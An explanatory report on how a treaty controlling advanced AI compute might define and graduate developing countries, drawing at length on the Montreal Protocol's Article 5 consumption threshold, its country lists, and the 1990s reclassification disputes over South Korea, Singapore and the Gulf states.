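# Who counts as a developing country in an AI agreement: eligibility and graduation rules

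## What an eligibility rule decides, and why an AI agreement would need one

Many agreements on trade and the environment set lighter or later obligations for developing countries than for rich ones. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, developing countries could delay compliance with the controls by ten years. The UN climate convention of 1992 places its firmest duties on a list of named, mostly rich states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members that call themselves developing use longer deadlines and looser rules. International law has no general definition of a developing country, so each agreement needs its own *eligibility rule* to decide who qualifies. Because these rules differ, Turkey is a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but appears in the climate convention's Annex I, the list of industrialised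 states.

A country that qualifies as developing usually gets a *grace period*, a fixed delay before an obligation applies to it. *Graduation* is when a country loses developing-country status and takes on the full obligations. An agreement to control the most powerful AI systems would need rules for both qualifying and graduating, and it might need the graduation rules early. A country with money and electricity can go from almost no AI data centres to very large ones in a few years, much faster than countries have usually gone from poor to rich.

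### Why some states get more time

One reason for lighter duties is that a state with little responsibility for a problem should do less to fix it, or do it later. This reasoning supports a test based on contribution, such as tonnes emitted or kilograms of a chemical used. For AI, the measure might be the number of advanced chips a country has, or the number of large models its companies have trained. Drafters would also have to choose whether to count per person or in total, and whether to count only this year's activity or all activity to date. A populous country may look like a minor contributor per person but a major one in total.

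Capacity is separate from responsibility. A government without engineers, inspectors or spare money cannot comply on time, however willing it is and whatever its share of the blame. The natural test of capacity is income per person, or some measure of how well a country's institutions work. The climate convention combines responsibility and capacity in one phrase, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but a country can have one without the other. An oil exporter, for example, may be rich and still have contributed little to the problem at hand.

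Some states also offer extra time as a bargaining concession to get others to sign, because a control agreement is less effective when the controlled activity can move to a country outside it. By this reasoning, the states that deserve generous terms are the ones that could do the most damage by staying out. No statistical office publishes a measure of that damage, so negotiators settle the question among themselves, and the result tends to be a list of countries or a right for each state to classify itself.

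If an agreement limited very large AI training projects, Chad would qualify as a developing country under a test of responsibility or a test of capacity, though its absence would barely affect the other parties. The United Arab Emirates would fail any income test, but it can afford to host enormous data centres, so the other parties would badly want it to join. India has a low income per person, a huge population and a large technology sector, so its result would depend on whether the test divides by population. Nobody would dispute Chad's eligibility, but parties would argue over countries like the United Arab Emirates and India.

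### The four parts of an eligibility rule

The first part of an eligibility rule is the criterion. It can be a number, as in the Montreal Protocol, where a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. It can also be a list of countries or a state's own declaration that it is developing. A numerical criterion can account for changes in a country, provided someone keeps measuring. A list makes clear who qualifies when the agreement is signed, but it goes out of date as countries change.

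Someone then has to apply the criterion, and they need data to do so. For ozone-depleting chemicals, governments report their own production and trade. For income, the World Bank calculates national figures and sorts economies into income groups every year, so a treaty can use its results. AI has no official data series of this kind. The companies that make, buy and rent chips hold most of the information about them, and outside researchers work from estimates. A treaty would have to specify whose figures count and what happens to a state that reports late or not at all.

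The third part is what the status brings, which can be extra time, money, looser limits, or a mixture. An agreement can grant these separately, so it could give a state extra years but no money. Extra time does little harm while the qualifying states are small users, but much more if their use is growing fast. Funding has to come from donors, who will want a say in who receives it. A looser limit gives companies a reason to move the controlled activity to wherever the limit is loosest.

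The last thing an eligibility rule decides is how the status ends. It can lapse automatically when a country crosses a threshold, end by a decision of the other parties or at the country's own request, or never end. The more valuable the status is, the harder a government will try to keep it, so few countries are likely to graduate if an agreement attaches large benefits to the status and lets each beneficiary decide when to give it up.

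### Compute, and why an agreement would regulate it

*Compute* is the field's word for the processing power behind AI. Developers train a model by using chips to carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in operations per second, while a training run is measured in total operations, which is the speed multiplied by the time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

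Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The conversion is a convention, since the ratios between chips change at lower numerical precision and don't account for differences in memory and networking. Any treaty using the unit would have to specify how to calculate it.

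A small calculation shows how speed and total relate. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and pass the EU's line in about 29 days. One thousand of them get there too, in about 290 days. A limit on training runs therefore needs the total, while a test for countries would more naturally look at *national compute*, the combined processing capacity of the AI chips attributed to a country, whether by where the chips are or by who owns them.

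Treaty drafters favor regulating compute for practical reasons. Software copies easily and leaves little trace, whereas the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and equipment from a small number of suppliers. More training compute has also generally produced more capable models, although better methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are primarily in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Some treaty drafts therefore propose the same cap on training runs for every state.

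Given that concentration, an agreement that consisted only of one high cap would have little need to sort countries. The cap would affect only projects that a few companies in two countries can afford, so everyone else would be exempt in practice. But if enforcing the cap requires every party to register its chips, license data centres, admit inspectors and staff a regulator, the cost falls on Malawi as well as on the United States. A cap could also restrict later growth. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the fear that limits on AI development in less-developed countries would hinder them from catching up with larger economies. A state with no large data centres loses nothing from a cap this year, but it may lose a good deal in ten years if the cap holds it below what the leaders had already built before they signed.

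### What AI instruments say about developing countries

As of December 2026, binding AI controls with grace periods for a class of countries exist only as proposals. States have negotiated one treaty on how AI may be used and several non-binding UN texts, but none contains an eligibility rule that decides which countries get lighter duties.

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Each party must manage the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, set up independent oversight, and report within two years of joining. These duties are the same for all parties, and the convention has no grace period and never mentions developing countries. The "graduated and differentiated"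 measures it calls for vary with the severity and probability of harm, though a reader of climate or trade law might take the phrase to mean a distinction between countries. The financial provisions disadvantage poorer countries outside the Council of Europe. A party that is not a member of the Council has to help pay for the parties' meetings, and the convention encourages parties to help other states comply only if those states have not yet joined.

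The convention lets every party, rich or poor, choose how to deal with private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces this choice to the United States, which would not accept binding rules on its private sector and had the backing of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Many EU governments preferred a looser text with many members to a strict one with few. The negotiators made a concession to gain participation, as treaty-makers often do, but they loosened the duty for every party, and the states that had asked for this were rich.

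The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union. No African state has signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting cannot join until the convention is in force and the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The few signatures from these regions are therefore not good evidence of what poorer countries think of equal duties.

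The UN texts, by contrast, refer often to developing countries but impose no binding duties. In the *Global Digital Compact*, adopted in September 2024, governments promise to help developing countries build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI, and they ask the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance it. The compact singles out the least developed, landlocked and small island states, and adds the "specific challenges facing middle-income countries", which broadens the group considerably. Governments are to carry it out "taking into account different national realities, capacities and levels of development", which leaves each state to judge its own level. The compact neither defines a developing country nor gives one a separate set of obligations, but because it is not binding, the omission has so far had little practical effect.

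The compact led to two new bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both. The resolution places no duties on states, but it uses the term "developing country" to allot seats. The panel and the Dialogue must each have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the resolution defines neither term. The lack of a definition caused no difficulty for the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, which Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired. The co-chairs for 2027 come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN announced the pair without saying which holds the developing-country seat. The World Bank classes both as high-income economies,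 so neither would have qualified for that seat under a simple income test.

A vague definition of "developing country" does no harm when only a co-chair's seat is at stake, but the benefits now being requested are larger. At the Geneva meeting, the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argued that most developing and least-developed countries lack the capabilities to build, govern and benefit from AI, and asked for a framework that shares the benefits. In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, particularly in developing countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If governments ever fund such requests at scale, someone will have to decide whether countries such as Saint Kitts and Nevis are eligible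 to apply.

China has promoted a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to further international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). States began signing WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, calls WAICO a "developing-country-oriented" counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI. That partnership is a grouping of governments based on the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Wealthier states have been able to sign the WAICO agreement too. Brunei, a high-income oil producer, signed on 31 July alongside Togo and Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu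 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Developing countries were also offered 5,000 AI training places at the July conference where WAICO was launched, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

Academic proposals come closer to treating countries differently, mostly by borrowing from the environmental treaties. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* recommends an AI agreement modelled on the 2015 climate accord, with phased implementation, "accommodations for developing nations" and technical assistance. Its abstract gives no test for who counts as a developing nation. This omission is easy to overlook because each state sets its own target under the Paris model, so a poor country can promise less without first being classified. However, a state can choose a weak target and need not meet even that one, as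 the Harvard International Review article also points out. This would be a serious flaw in a limit on dangerous AI systems. Technical assistance would still raise the question of eligibility, because help has to go to some countries and not to others.

The other common model is the framework convention, a treaty of general duties that later protocols make specific. The ozone regime followed this model, with the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that such a convention may be the most workable option for AI if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations on the points where states already agree. They also complain that most proposals for new AI institutions skip the details of treaty design and rely on superficial analogies with existing bodies. Such analogies can hide the question of eligibility,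 because the ozone and climate regimes both use framework conventions but put the eligibility rule in different places. The ozone negotiators wrote it into the protocol, next to the controls it would delay. The climate negotiators attached their lists of countries to the parent convention before anyone had agreed on a binding target, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 kept the division.

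## The Montreal Protocol's per-capita consumption threshold

*Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), opens with the Montreal Protocol's eligibility rule. A party must be a developing country, and its consumption of the chemicals in the treaty's Annex A must be under the 0.3-kilogram per-capita threshold, either on the day the protocol enters into force for it or at any later time until 1 January 1999. A party that meets both conditions becomes an *Article 5 party* and receives the ten-year grace period.

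Annex A lists the first chemicals the treaty controlled: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and three halons, used to put out fires. In 1990 the parties added Annex B, which covers more CFCs and two solvents, but they did not change the eligibility test. Heavy use of the new chemicals therefore did not disqualify a country, although countries that qualified faced a separate limit on them.

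The 0.3 kilograms is a weighted figure. Under the formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a government multiplies its production, imports and exports of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. It then adds production and imports and subtracts exports to get its *calculated consumption*. The formula counts only chemicals in bulk, not those already inside a product. If a factory fills air conditioners with CFCs and ships them abroad, the CFCs count towards the consumption of the factory's country, and the countries that buy the machines report nothing. The drafters of a test based on AI chips would similarly have to decide which country's total includes the chips in a data centre whose customers are all overseas.

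### What the status brings

The ten-year grace period for Article 5 parties became fourteen years for CFCs. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Article 5 parties still counted their ten years from the London deadline, so they had until 2010.

The same status gives a country later deadlines for chemicals that the treaty did not cover in 1987. Article 5 parties have until 2030 to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging substitutes for CFCs, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. Their final reduction in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, is due in 2045, or in 2047 for a group with an even slower schedule. Countries do not have to pass the 0.3-kilogram test again for these schedules,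 so one that used few CFCs in the 1990s can still have extra time for other chemicals in the 2040s.

Article 5 parties can also apply to the *Multilateral Fund*, which pays their agreed extra costs of compliance. The treaty states that their ability to comply will depend on this funding and on technology transfer. If either falls short, an Article 5 party may notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations, and no non-compliance proceedings may be started against it until the parties have met to consider the matter.

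Article 5 status also affects voting. When the parties fail to reach consensus on tighter controls, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most of the Article 5 parties and most of the others. Developing countries can therefore block a change as a group, which gives them a reason to keep the group large.

One restriction guards against companies moving production to wherever the deadlines are latest. The extra years are for meeting a party's "basic domestic needs". At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties agreed that this does not allow a country to make more CFC-containing goods to supply other countries.

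### The ceilings and the baseline

Article 5 parties must also keep their consumption of Annex A chemicals within the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person throughout the grace period. The cap for Annex B chemicals is 0.2 kilograms per person. When the grace period ends, each party must freeze and then cut its consumption from a baseline. For each annex, the baseline is the cap or the party's average consumption, whichever is lower. The average covers 1995 to 1997 for Annex A and 1998 to 2000 for Annex B.

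Take an invented country of 20 million people. In the year it joins, it makes 3,000 tonnes of CFC-12, imports 500 tonnes of CFC-113 and 100 tonnes of halon 1301, and exports 200 tonnes of CFC-12. The weights are 1 for CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon 1301, so its calculated consumption is

(3,000 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) + (100 × 10) − (200 × 1) = 4,200 tonnes,

or 0.21 kilograms per person. It qualifies, provided the other parties accept that it is a developing country. The ceiling for 20 million people is 6,000 tonnes, so the country can raise its consumption by more than 40 per cent without breaking the treaty.

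Suppose the country's population stays the same, it stops using halons, and it uses 5,000, 5,600 and 6,200 tonnes of CFCs in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Its baseline is the average, 5,600 tonnes or 0.28 kilograms per person, even though it exceeded the ceiling in 1997. It must use no more than 5,600 tonnes a year from July 1999, and none from 2010. If it had used 6,000, 6,600 and 7,200 tonnes, the average would have been 6,600 tonnes, and the rule would have reduced the baseline to 6,000. The "whichever is lower" clause matters mainly for countries that exceed the ceiling in some years, because a party that stays within the ceiling every year will hardly ever have an average above it.

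The original 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 5* already set 1995 to 1997 as the baseline, so governments knew eight years ahead that consuming more in those years would give them a larger allowance afterwards. Industrialised countries could not raise their baseline this way, because theirs was 1986, which was over when they signed. An AI agreement could give governments a similar incentive to buy more chips if it announced that it would count each country's chips in a future year.

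### Where the 0.3 kilograms came from

The negotiators first considered a threshold based on the world average consumption per person. At a session in Vienna in February 1987, a working group on developing countries listed several options, according to UNEP's report of the meeting. One would have let developing countries increase their use up to the current world average per person. Another would have exempted any party below that average, developing or not, from the first round of cuts. The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) estimated world consumption in 1986 at about 1,140,000 tonnes. Divided among roughly 5 billion people, that is 0.23 kilograms each.

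Specific numbers appeared in April, after Canada proposed an article on "low consuming countries". The version in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) would have exempted states, for either five or ten years, if their 1986 consumption was below either 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person. Some experts suggested adding a level above which no country could be exempt, which resembles the later ceiling. The subgroup responsible met only once, and Venezuela complained that it had not examined the subject in enough depth.

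UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (July 1987) left both pairs of numbers open. It noted that the substantive work on the article was unfinished and asked the Montreal meeting to give it priority. The article still applied to any low-consuming party, rich or poor. The text that governments adopted on 16 September raised the consumption threshold to 0.3, chose the longer delay, and limited the arrangement to developing countries.

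The drafts contain no calculation behind any of these figures, and 0.3 is higher than either option in the April and July texts. A change in who was negotiating may partly explain the increase. Of the 33 states at the April session, 11 (a third) were later on the treaty's list of developing countries. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) names 55 participating states at Montreal, and 29 of them (slightly more than half) were on that list. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with the increase.

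Restricting the rule to developing countries excluded some industrialised countries whose consumption was also low. In 1992 the parties adopted a minor concession on HCFC allowances for industrialised parties that had consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. If consumption had been the only test, such countries could have claimed the ten-year delay.

By a rough estimate, the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person was about a third of per-capita consumption in the richest countries. Argentina's delegate told the April session that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the pollution. If they also accounted for 80 per cent of consumption in 1986, their roughly 1.2 billion people used about 0.76 kilograms each. Soviet consumption seems to have been below that average. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher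 1992) explains that the Soviet Union won permission to finish CFC plants it had already planned or begun, on condition that its consumption stayed at or below 0.5 kilograms per person. If the roughly 400 million people in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe used that much, the remaining industrialised countries, mainly the United States, Western Europe and Japan, used about 0.9 kilograms per person.

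Even so, a country of a billion people could use 300,000 tonnes a year and stay within the ceiling. That is more than a quarter of what the world used in 1986. If all 3.8 billion people in developing countries had used 0.3 kilograms each, they would have used 1.14 million tonnes, as much as the whole world did in 1986. The negotiators were relying on most countries never getting near the ceiling, or on substitutes arriving before they got near it.

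### A list in place of a definition

The Protocol's 1987 text does not define a developing country, so at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties named 130 countries as developing. *Decision I/12E* (1989), in the environmental law database Ecolex, gives the full list without reasons for including each country.

Gallagher found that the parties based the list on the membership of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, which had 126 members at the time. They then added Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia. States join the Group of 77 for political reasons and do not have to pass an economic test, so the list included Kuwait, Singapore and South Korea alongside Chad and Nepal. It also included Romania and Yugoslavia, two European states with communist governments that belonged to the coalition. Hungary and Poland did not belong, so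 they had to meet the industrialised countries' deadlines.

To qualify, a country must therefore be on the list of developing countries as well as meet the consumption threshold. A poor country outside the Group of 77 could use no CFCs and still not qualify until the other parties agreed to add it to the list.

Turkey was the first case. In 1991, in UNEP's *Decision III/5*, the parties accepted it as a developing country and noted that the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme all classified it as one, in effect borrowing those organisations' definitions. The parties also asked a working group to "study and fully define the criteria" for future applications and to report within two years.

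The working group reported in 1992 and recommended having no criteria. The parties took note of this in Decision IV/7 (reproduced on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties) and have considered applications one at a time since. The decision gives no reasons. Case-by-case treatment suits a small number of unusual applicants, and it spared the parties a long argument over definitions. It also protected the countries already on the list. Any written standard based on income would have drawn attention to Kuwait and Singapore, and a standard loose enough to include them would have made it hard to exclude several industrialised states.

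The drawback is that nobody can say in advance which countries qualify, because there is no set standard. An applicant cannot cite one if the other parties reject it, and the parties cannot cite one if they think a listed country has become too rich.

### Proving consumption, and exceeding the ceiling

The consumption condition does depend on evidence, and at first the parties were strict about it. Under Decision II/10, from 1990, a developing country could not have Article 5 treatment until it had sent the secretariat complete data showing that it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The secretariat had to publish one list of countries that had done so and another of countries that appeared to qualify on incomplete or estimated figures. The parties also confirmed that consumption data would not be confidential, so governments could check each other's claims.

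Many governments had trouble producing the figures, and within a year the parties relaxed the requirement. If the secretariat estimated that a developing country consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person, the country could meet its duty to report 1986 data by accepting the estimate. The parties treated all developing countries as qualifying except a few that first came out above the threshold, and they reclassified some of those in 1993 and 1994.

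This leniency probably did little harm. For a country far below the threshold, an error of 20 or 30 per cent in the estimate would not have changed the result. Only countries near 0.3 kilograms needed accurate data, and they tended to have enough industry and trade to keep customs records. The secretariat could also make its own estimates because chemicals cross borders in bulk and appear in trade statistics. Estimates of a country's AI chips would also have to be accurate enough to place it above or below a treaty's threshold, at least for countries near the threshold.

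The treaty forbids Article 5 parties from exceeding the ceiling but does not say what happens if one does. One reading is that the party loses its status and takes on the full obligations. The parties considered this possibility in 1991. In Decision III/13, they asked what base year should apply to such a country, which stage of the reduction schedule it should have to meet, and how long it should have to catch up. They also raised the case of a country that lost its status while sitting on the committee that ran the Multilateral Fund.

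A country that lost its developing-country status in 1994, for example, would have had to meet a 75 per cent cut from its 1986 level at once, after seven years in which the treaty had let its consumption grow. Penalising a small breach of the threshold so heavily would have been hard to defend and might have driven the country out of the treaty.

In 1992 the parties adopted a gentler approach in Decision IV/15, under which they consider a breach of the ceiling case by case when the developing country itself asks them to. The Implementation Committee, a small group of parties that handles compliance, can look for an "amicable solution" and recommend a reduction schedule or technical and financial help. A country that exceeds the limit may therefore receive more assistance, and the decision does not mention losing Article 5 status. For countries already in the group, the 0.3-kilogram limit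 is closer to a target than the real barrier it is for countries trying to enter.

### Joining and leaving the group

The 1989 list soon needed additions, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up. UNEP's *Definitions and classification*, the secretariat's index of decisions on the subject, records applications from Georgia in 1996, Moldova and South Africa in 1997, Kyrgyzstan in 2000, Armenia in 2002 and Turkmenistan in 2004. All six gained developing-country status. Five had been republics of the Soviet Union, which the treaty treated as industrialised. South Africa had been outside the Group of 77 under apartheid.

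A country can count as developing under the protocol and still lack the grace period, because Article 5 status also depends on consumption. Brunei had been on the protocol's list of developing countries since 1989, but in 1997 it asked the parties to reclassify it as operating under Article 5.

Article 5 allowed Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan to gain the status after the cut-off of 1 January 1999 because the cut-off applies only to the consumption condition. A state that had joined before 1999 needed to have been below 0.3 kilograms at some point before the cut-off, but the treaty sets no deadline for the other parties to accept a state as developing, so they could do that years later. A state that joins after the cut-off can still meet the consumption condition on the day the protocol enters into force for it. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, so this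 provision for late joiners would help only a newly independent country.

A country accepted as developing under the Protocol does not automatically qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund. The parties accepted South Africa as a developing country in 1997 and decided separately, in 2007, whether it was eligible for the Fund. Making separate decisions meant they could give a better-off applicant more time to comply without committing donors to pay for it.

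Five countries have left the list at their own request: Slovenia in 2000, Malta in 2004, Cyprus in 2005, Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004, and Romania and Croatia joined in the year they left the list. EU law holds members to the industrialised countries' schedule for ozone-depleting chemicals, so a later deadline under the protocol was no longer of much use to them. The timing suggests that joining the EU, more than any change in their wealth or CFC consumption, prompted the requests.

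The protocol has no procedure for removing a country from the list when it becomes rich, and the parties have never removed one for that reason. As of June 2026, the secretariat's index showed no change of classification after Croatia's.

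## How South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states gained and kept Article 5 status

South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia are rich but still count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol. Several of the wealthier states did not get the protocol's grace period at first. They were on the 1989 list of developing countries, but they used too many CFCs and halons per person to qualify, or the secretariat believed they did. For a few years in the early 1990s, they faced the same deadlines as the United States and received bills for the Multilateral Fund.

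### Nine states outside the group

A developing country that joined the protocol had three months to send the secretariat its consumption figures for the base year, 1986. In June 1991 the secretariat reported that Bahrain, Jordan, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates fell outside Article 5 based on their figures. Jordan objected that its figures were wrong. The parties gave it time to send better ones, and it became an Article 5 party on the revised data. The other four did not dispute the result, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993), so the parties added them to the list of states that pay into the Fund.

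South Korea was not yet a party. It joined in February 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's records, almost three years after Singapore. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989) gives April 1989 as the date Singapore's membership took effect. In November 1992 the parties put South Korea on the list of contributors as well.

By September 1993 the secretariat counted nine developing countries outside Article 5, which it had classed on different kinds of evidence. Cyprus, Singapore and South Korea had reported consumption above the limit. Brunei, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had reported nothing, so the secretariat had relied on other sources. Bahrain and Malta had just sent figures for 1991 that put them below the limit. The basis for the UAE's classification is unclear, because the secretariat listed it in one paragraph among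 the states classed in 1991 on their own data, and in the next among those that had sent none. Oman and Qatar, the other two Gulf states, were not among the nine.

| State | Basis for placing it outside Article 5 | Billed for 1991–93 | Paid by September 1993 | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Its own 1986 data, which it later corrected | $69,428 | Nothing | Article 5 status from 1991 |
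| Brunei | Secretariat's information | $14,127 | Nothing | Article 5 status from 1995 |
| Cyprus | Its own data | $26,647 | Nothing | Left the developing-country list in 2005 |
| Kuwait | Secretariat's information | $286,549 | Nothing | An Article 5 party by 2014 |
| Malta | Its own data | $28,052 | All of it | Article 5 status from 1991; left the list in 2004 |
| Saudi Arabia | Secretariat's information | $756,928 | Nothing | An Article 5 party by 2014 |
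| Singapore | Its own data | $321,897 | $252,897 | An Article 5 party by 2014 |
| South Korea | Its own data | $919,330 | Nothing | Called itself eligible in October 1994 |
| UAE | Unclear | $559,999 | Nothing | An Article 5 party by 2014 |

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*, from November 1993, the parties noted that Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. They did not distinguish states that had reported such a figure from states that had reported nothing. They gave Malta and Bahrain Article 5 status, backdated to 1991, and did not mention Brunei. They promised to revise their finding on the first six if further data warranted it.

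### How obeying the stricter schedule earned a delay

Further data would almost certainly warrant a change in the nine states' status. A country on the developing list could qualify for Article 5 status if its consumption fell below 0.3 kilograms per person at any time before 1 January 1999. Countries outside Article 5 had to stop using halons by the start of 1994 and CFCs by the start of 1996. The secretariat pointed out in its 1993 note that the nine states might soon fall below the threshold by following this schedule, which would then entitle them to the one for developing countries.

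The cuts due in 1994 could already have brought some of the nine under the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. Industrialised countries had to cut their CFC consumption that year by 75 per cent from the 1986 level, so any compliant state that had used less than 1.2 kilograms per person in 1986 would have fallen below the limit. By 1996 a compliant state would have been near zero, with three years left to claim Article 5 status. A listed developing country could therefore fail the test permanently only if it broke the treaty.

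Once a state had qualified, it could stop cutting its consumption. The secretariat asked all nine states whether they would use the grace period, and asked the protocol's scientific and technical panels how the ozone layer would be affected if the nine stayed just below 0.3 kilograms per person. A rough estimate suggests that the damage would have been modest. The nine had about 70 million people, most of them South Korean, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used some 21,000 tonnes a year, less than 2 per cent of world use in 1986.

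An AI agreement could create the same problem if it set a compute threshold and let states qualify at any time. The full obligations would require a state above the threshold to cut its compute, and once it fell below the threshold, it could claim the lighter obligations.

### The cost to the Fund

The cost was a greater concern for donors. If the nine states became Article 5 parties, they could ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for their phase-out. The Fund's staff estimated that ending consumption in the nine would cost about $450 million and closing South Korea's production plants another $186 million. The total, $636 million, was more than donors were about to provide for the whole developing world, which was $455 million for 1994 to 1996 according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the protocol's Technology and Economic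 Assessment Panel (TEAP). The nine states' phase-out would have taken more than three years, so only part of the cost would have fallen in that period, but paying for it would still have displaced a great many projects in poorer countries.

The nine mattered far less as contributors, so donors would lose little by excusing them from paying but a great deal by letting them collect. Their combined share of the Fund was 2.6 per cent, most of it from Saudi Arabia (1.1 per cent) and South Korea (0.8 per cent). On a budget of $455 million, that is about $12 million over three years, but by September 1993 the nine had paid only about $281,000 of the nearly $3 million the parties had billed them.

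The Fund was also short of money, and at the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 1994 many delegates complained about unpaid contributions. The Group of 77 asked donors to pay on time and to reserve the money for Article 5 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994). South Korea and other wealthier countries classed as developing would have been competing with much poorer ones for the same budget.

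### Time without money

The parties settled the matter at Nairobi by separating the grace period from the funding. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a developing country that started outside Article 5 and later qualified could use "the remainder of the ten-year grace period", so it had the same 2010 deadline for CFCs as Chad or China.

Under the decision, the parties would also stop asking such a country to pay into the Fund, and would disregard any unpaid bills for years in which it turned out to qualify. Bahrain, which had paid nothing for years in which it was entitled to Article 5 treatment, therefore no longer owed $69,428. Malta had paid $28,052 for such years, but the decision made no provision for refunds. The secretariat had raised the question of refunds a year earlier.

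In return, the parties "urged" these countries not to ask the Fund for help with national programmes. The countries could still seek other assistance under Article 10 of the protocol, which governs the Fund. The parties did not define "national programmes", but the obvious meaning is the expensive work of converting a country's own factories and equipment. They also did not say what would happen if a country applied anyway, so the request was a political understanding that depended on each government's willingness to comply.

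South Korea agreed at once. Its delegate told the Nairobi meeting that the country was "clearly eligible" for the Fund but would no longer use that right for national programmes. He hoped this would leave more for other developing countries and help donor governments win support at home for their contributions. A delegate from a contributing country said that some affluent developing countries should not count on the Fund, and thanked them for their restraint. Another was glad that the parties had settled their differences over reclassification.

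South Korea gave up less than it might seem. It kept the later deadlines, which were valuable to a country that manufactured the chemicals itself, and it no longer owed nearly $1 million a year. It may also have judged that the Fund would never approve anything like $186 million for its plants. Donors avoided the largest new claims on their money without having to tell any government that it was too rich to be a developing country. The same division between deadlines and funding could suit an AI agreement in which a wealthy state wanted extra time to build a regulator but could easily pay for one.

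The decision's plea not to seek money had one exception. It did not apply to a country that the secretariat had first classed outside Article 5 "in the absence of complete data" if complete data later proved that classification wrong. A country that had sent no data but really had exceeded 0.3 kilograms in 1993 and cut back afterwards would not qualify, because its original classification had been correct.

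The parties also tightened the rules on data. A country could hold Article 5 status on incomplete figures for only two years, with an extension of at most two more if it had sought help in compiling them. A government could correct its figures for a past year, but this could not change its classification for that year. The secretariat had suggested a stricter rule that would have stopped any country after Jordan from gaining financially from corrected data.

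### When each state changed category

Brunei was the first of the nine to be affected by the rule on corrections. In 1997 it asked for Article 5 status and submitted revised figures for 1994 that showed consumption below the limit. The parties could not count corrected figures, so they relied on Brunei's figures for 1995 instead. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/33*, its status began on 1 January 1995. The rule delayed Brunei's recognition by one year but did not change its final deadlines.

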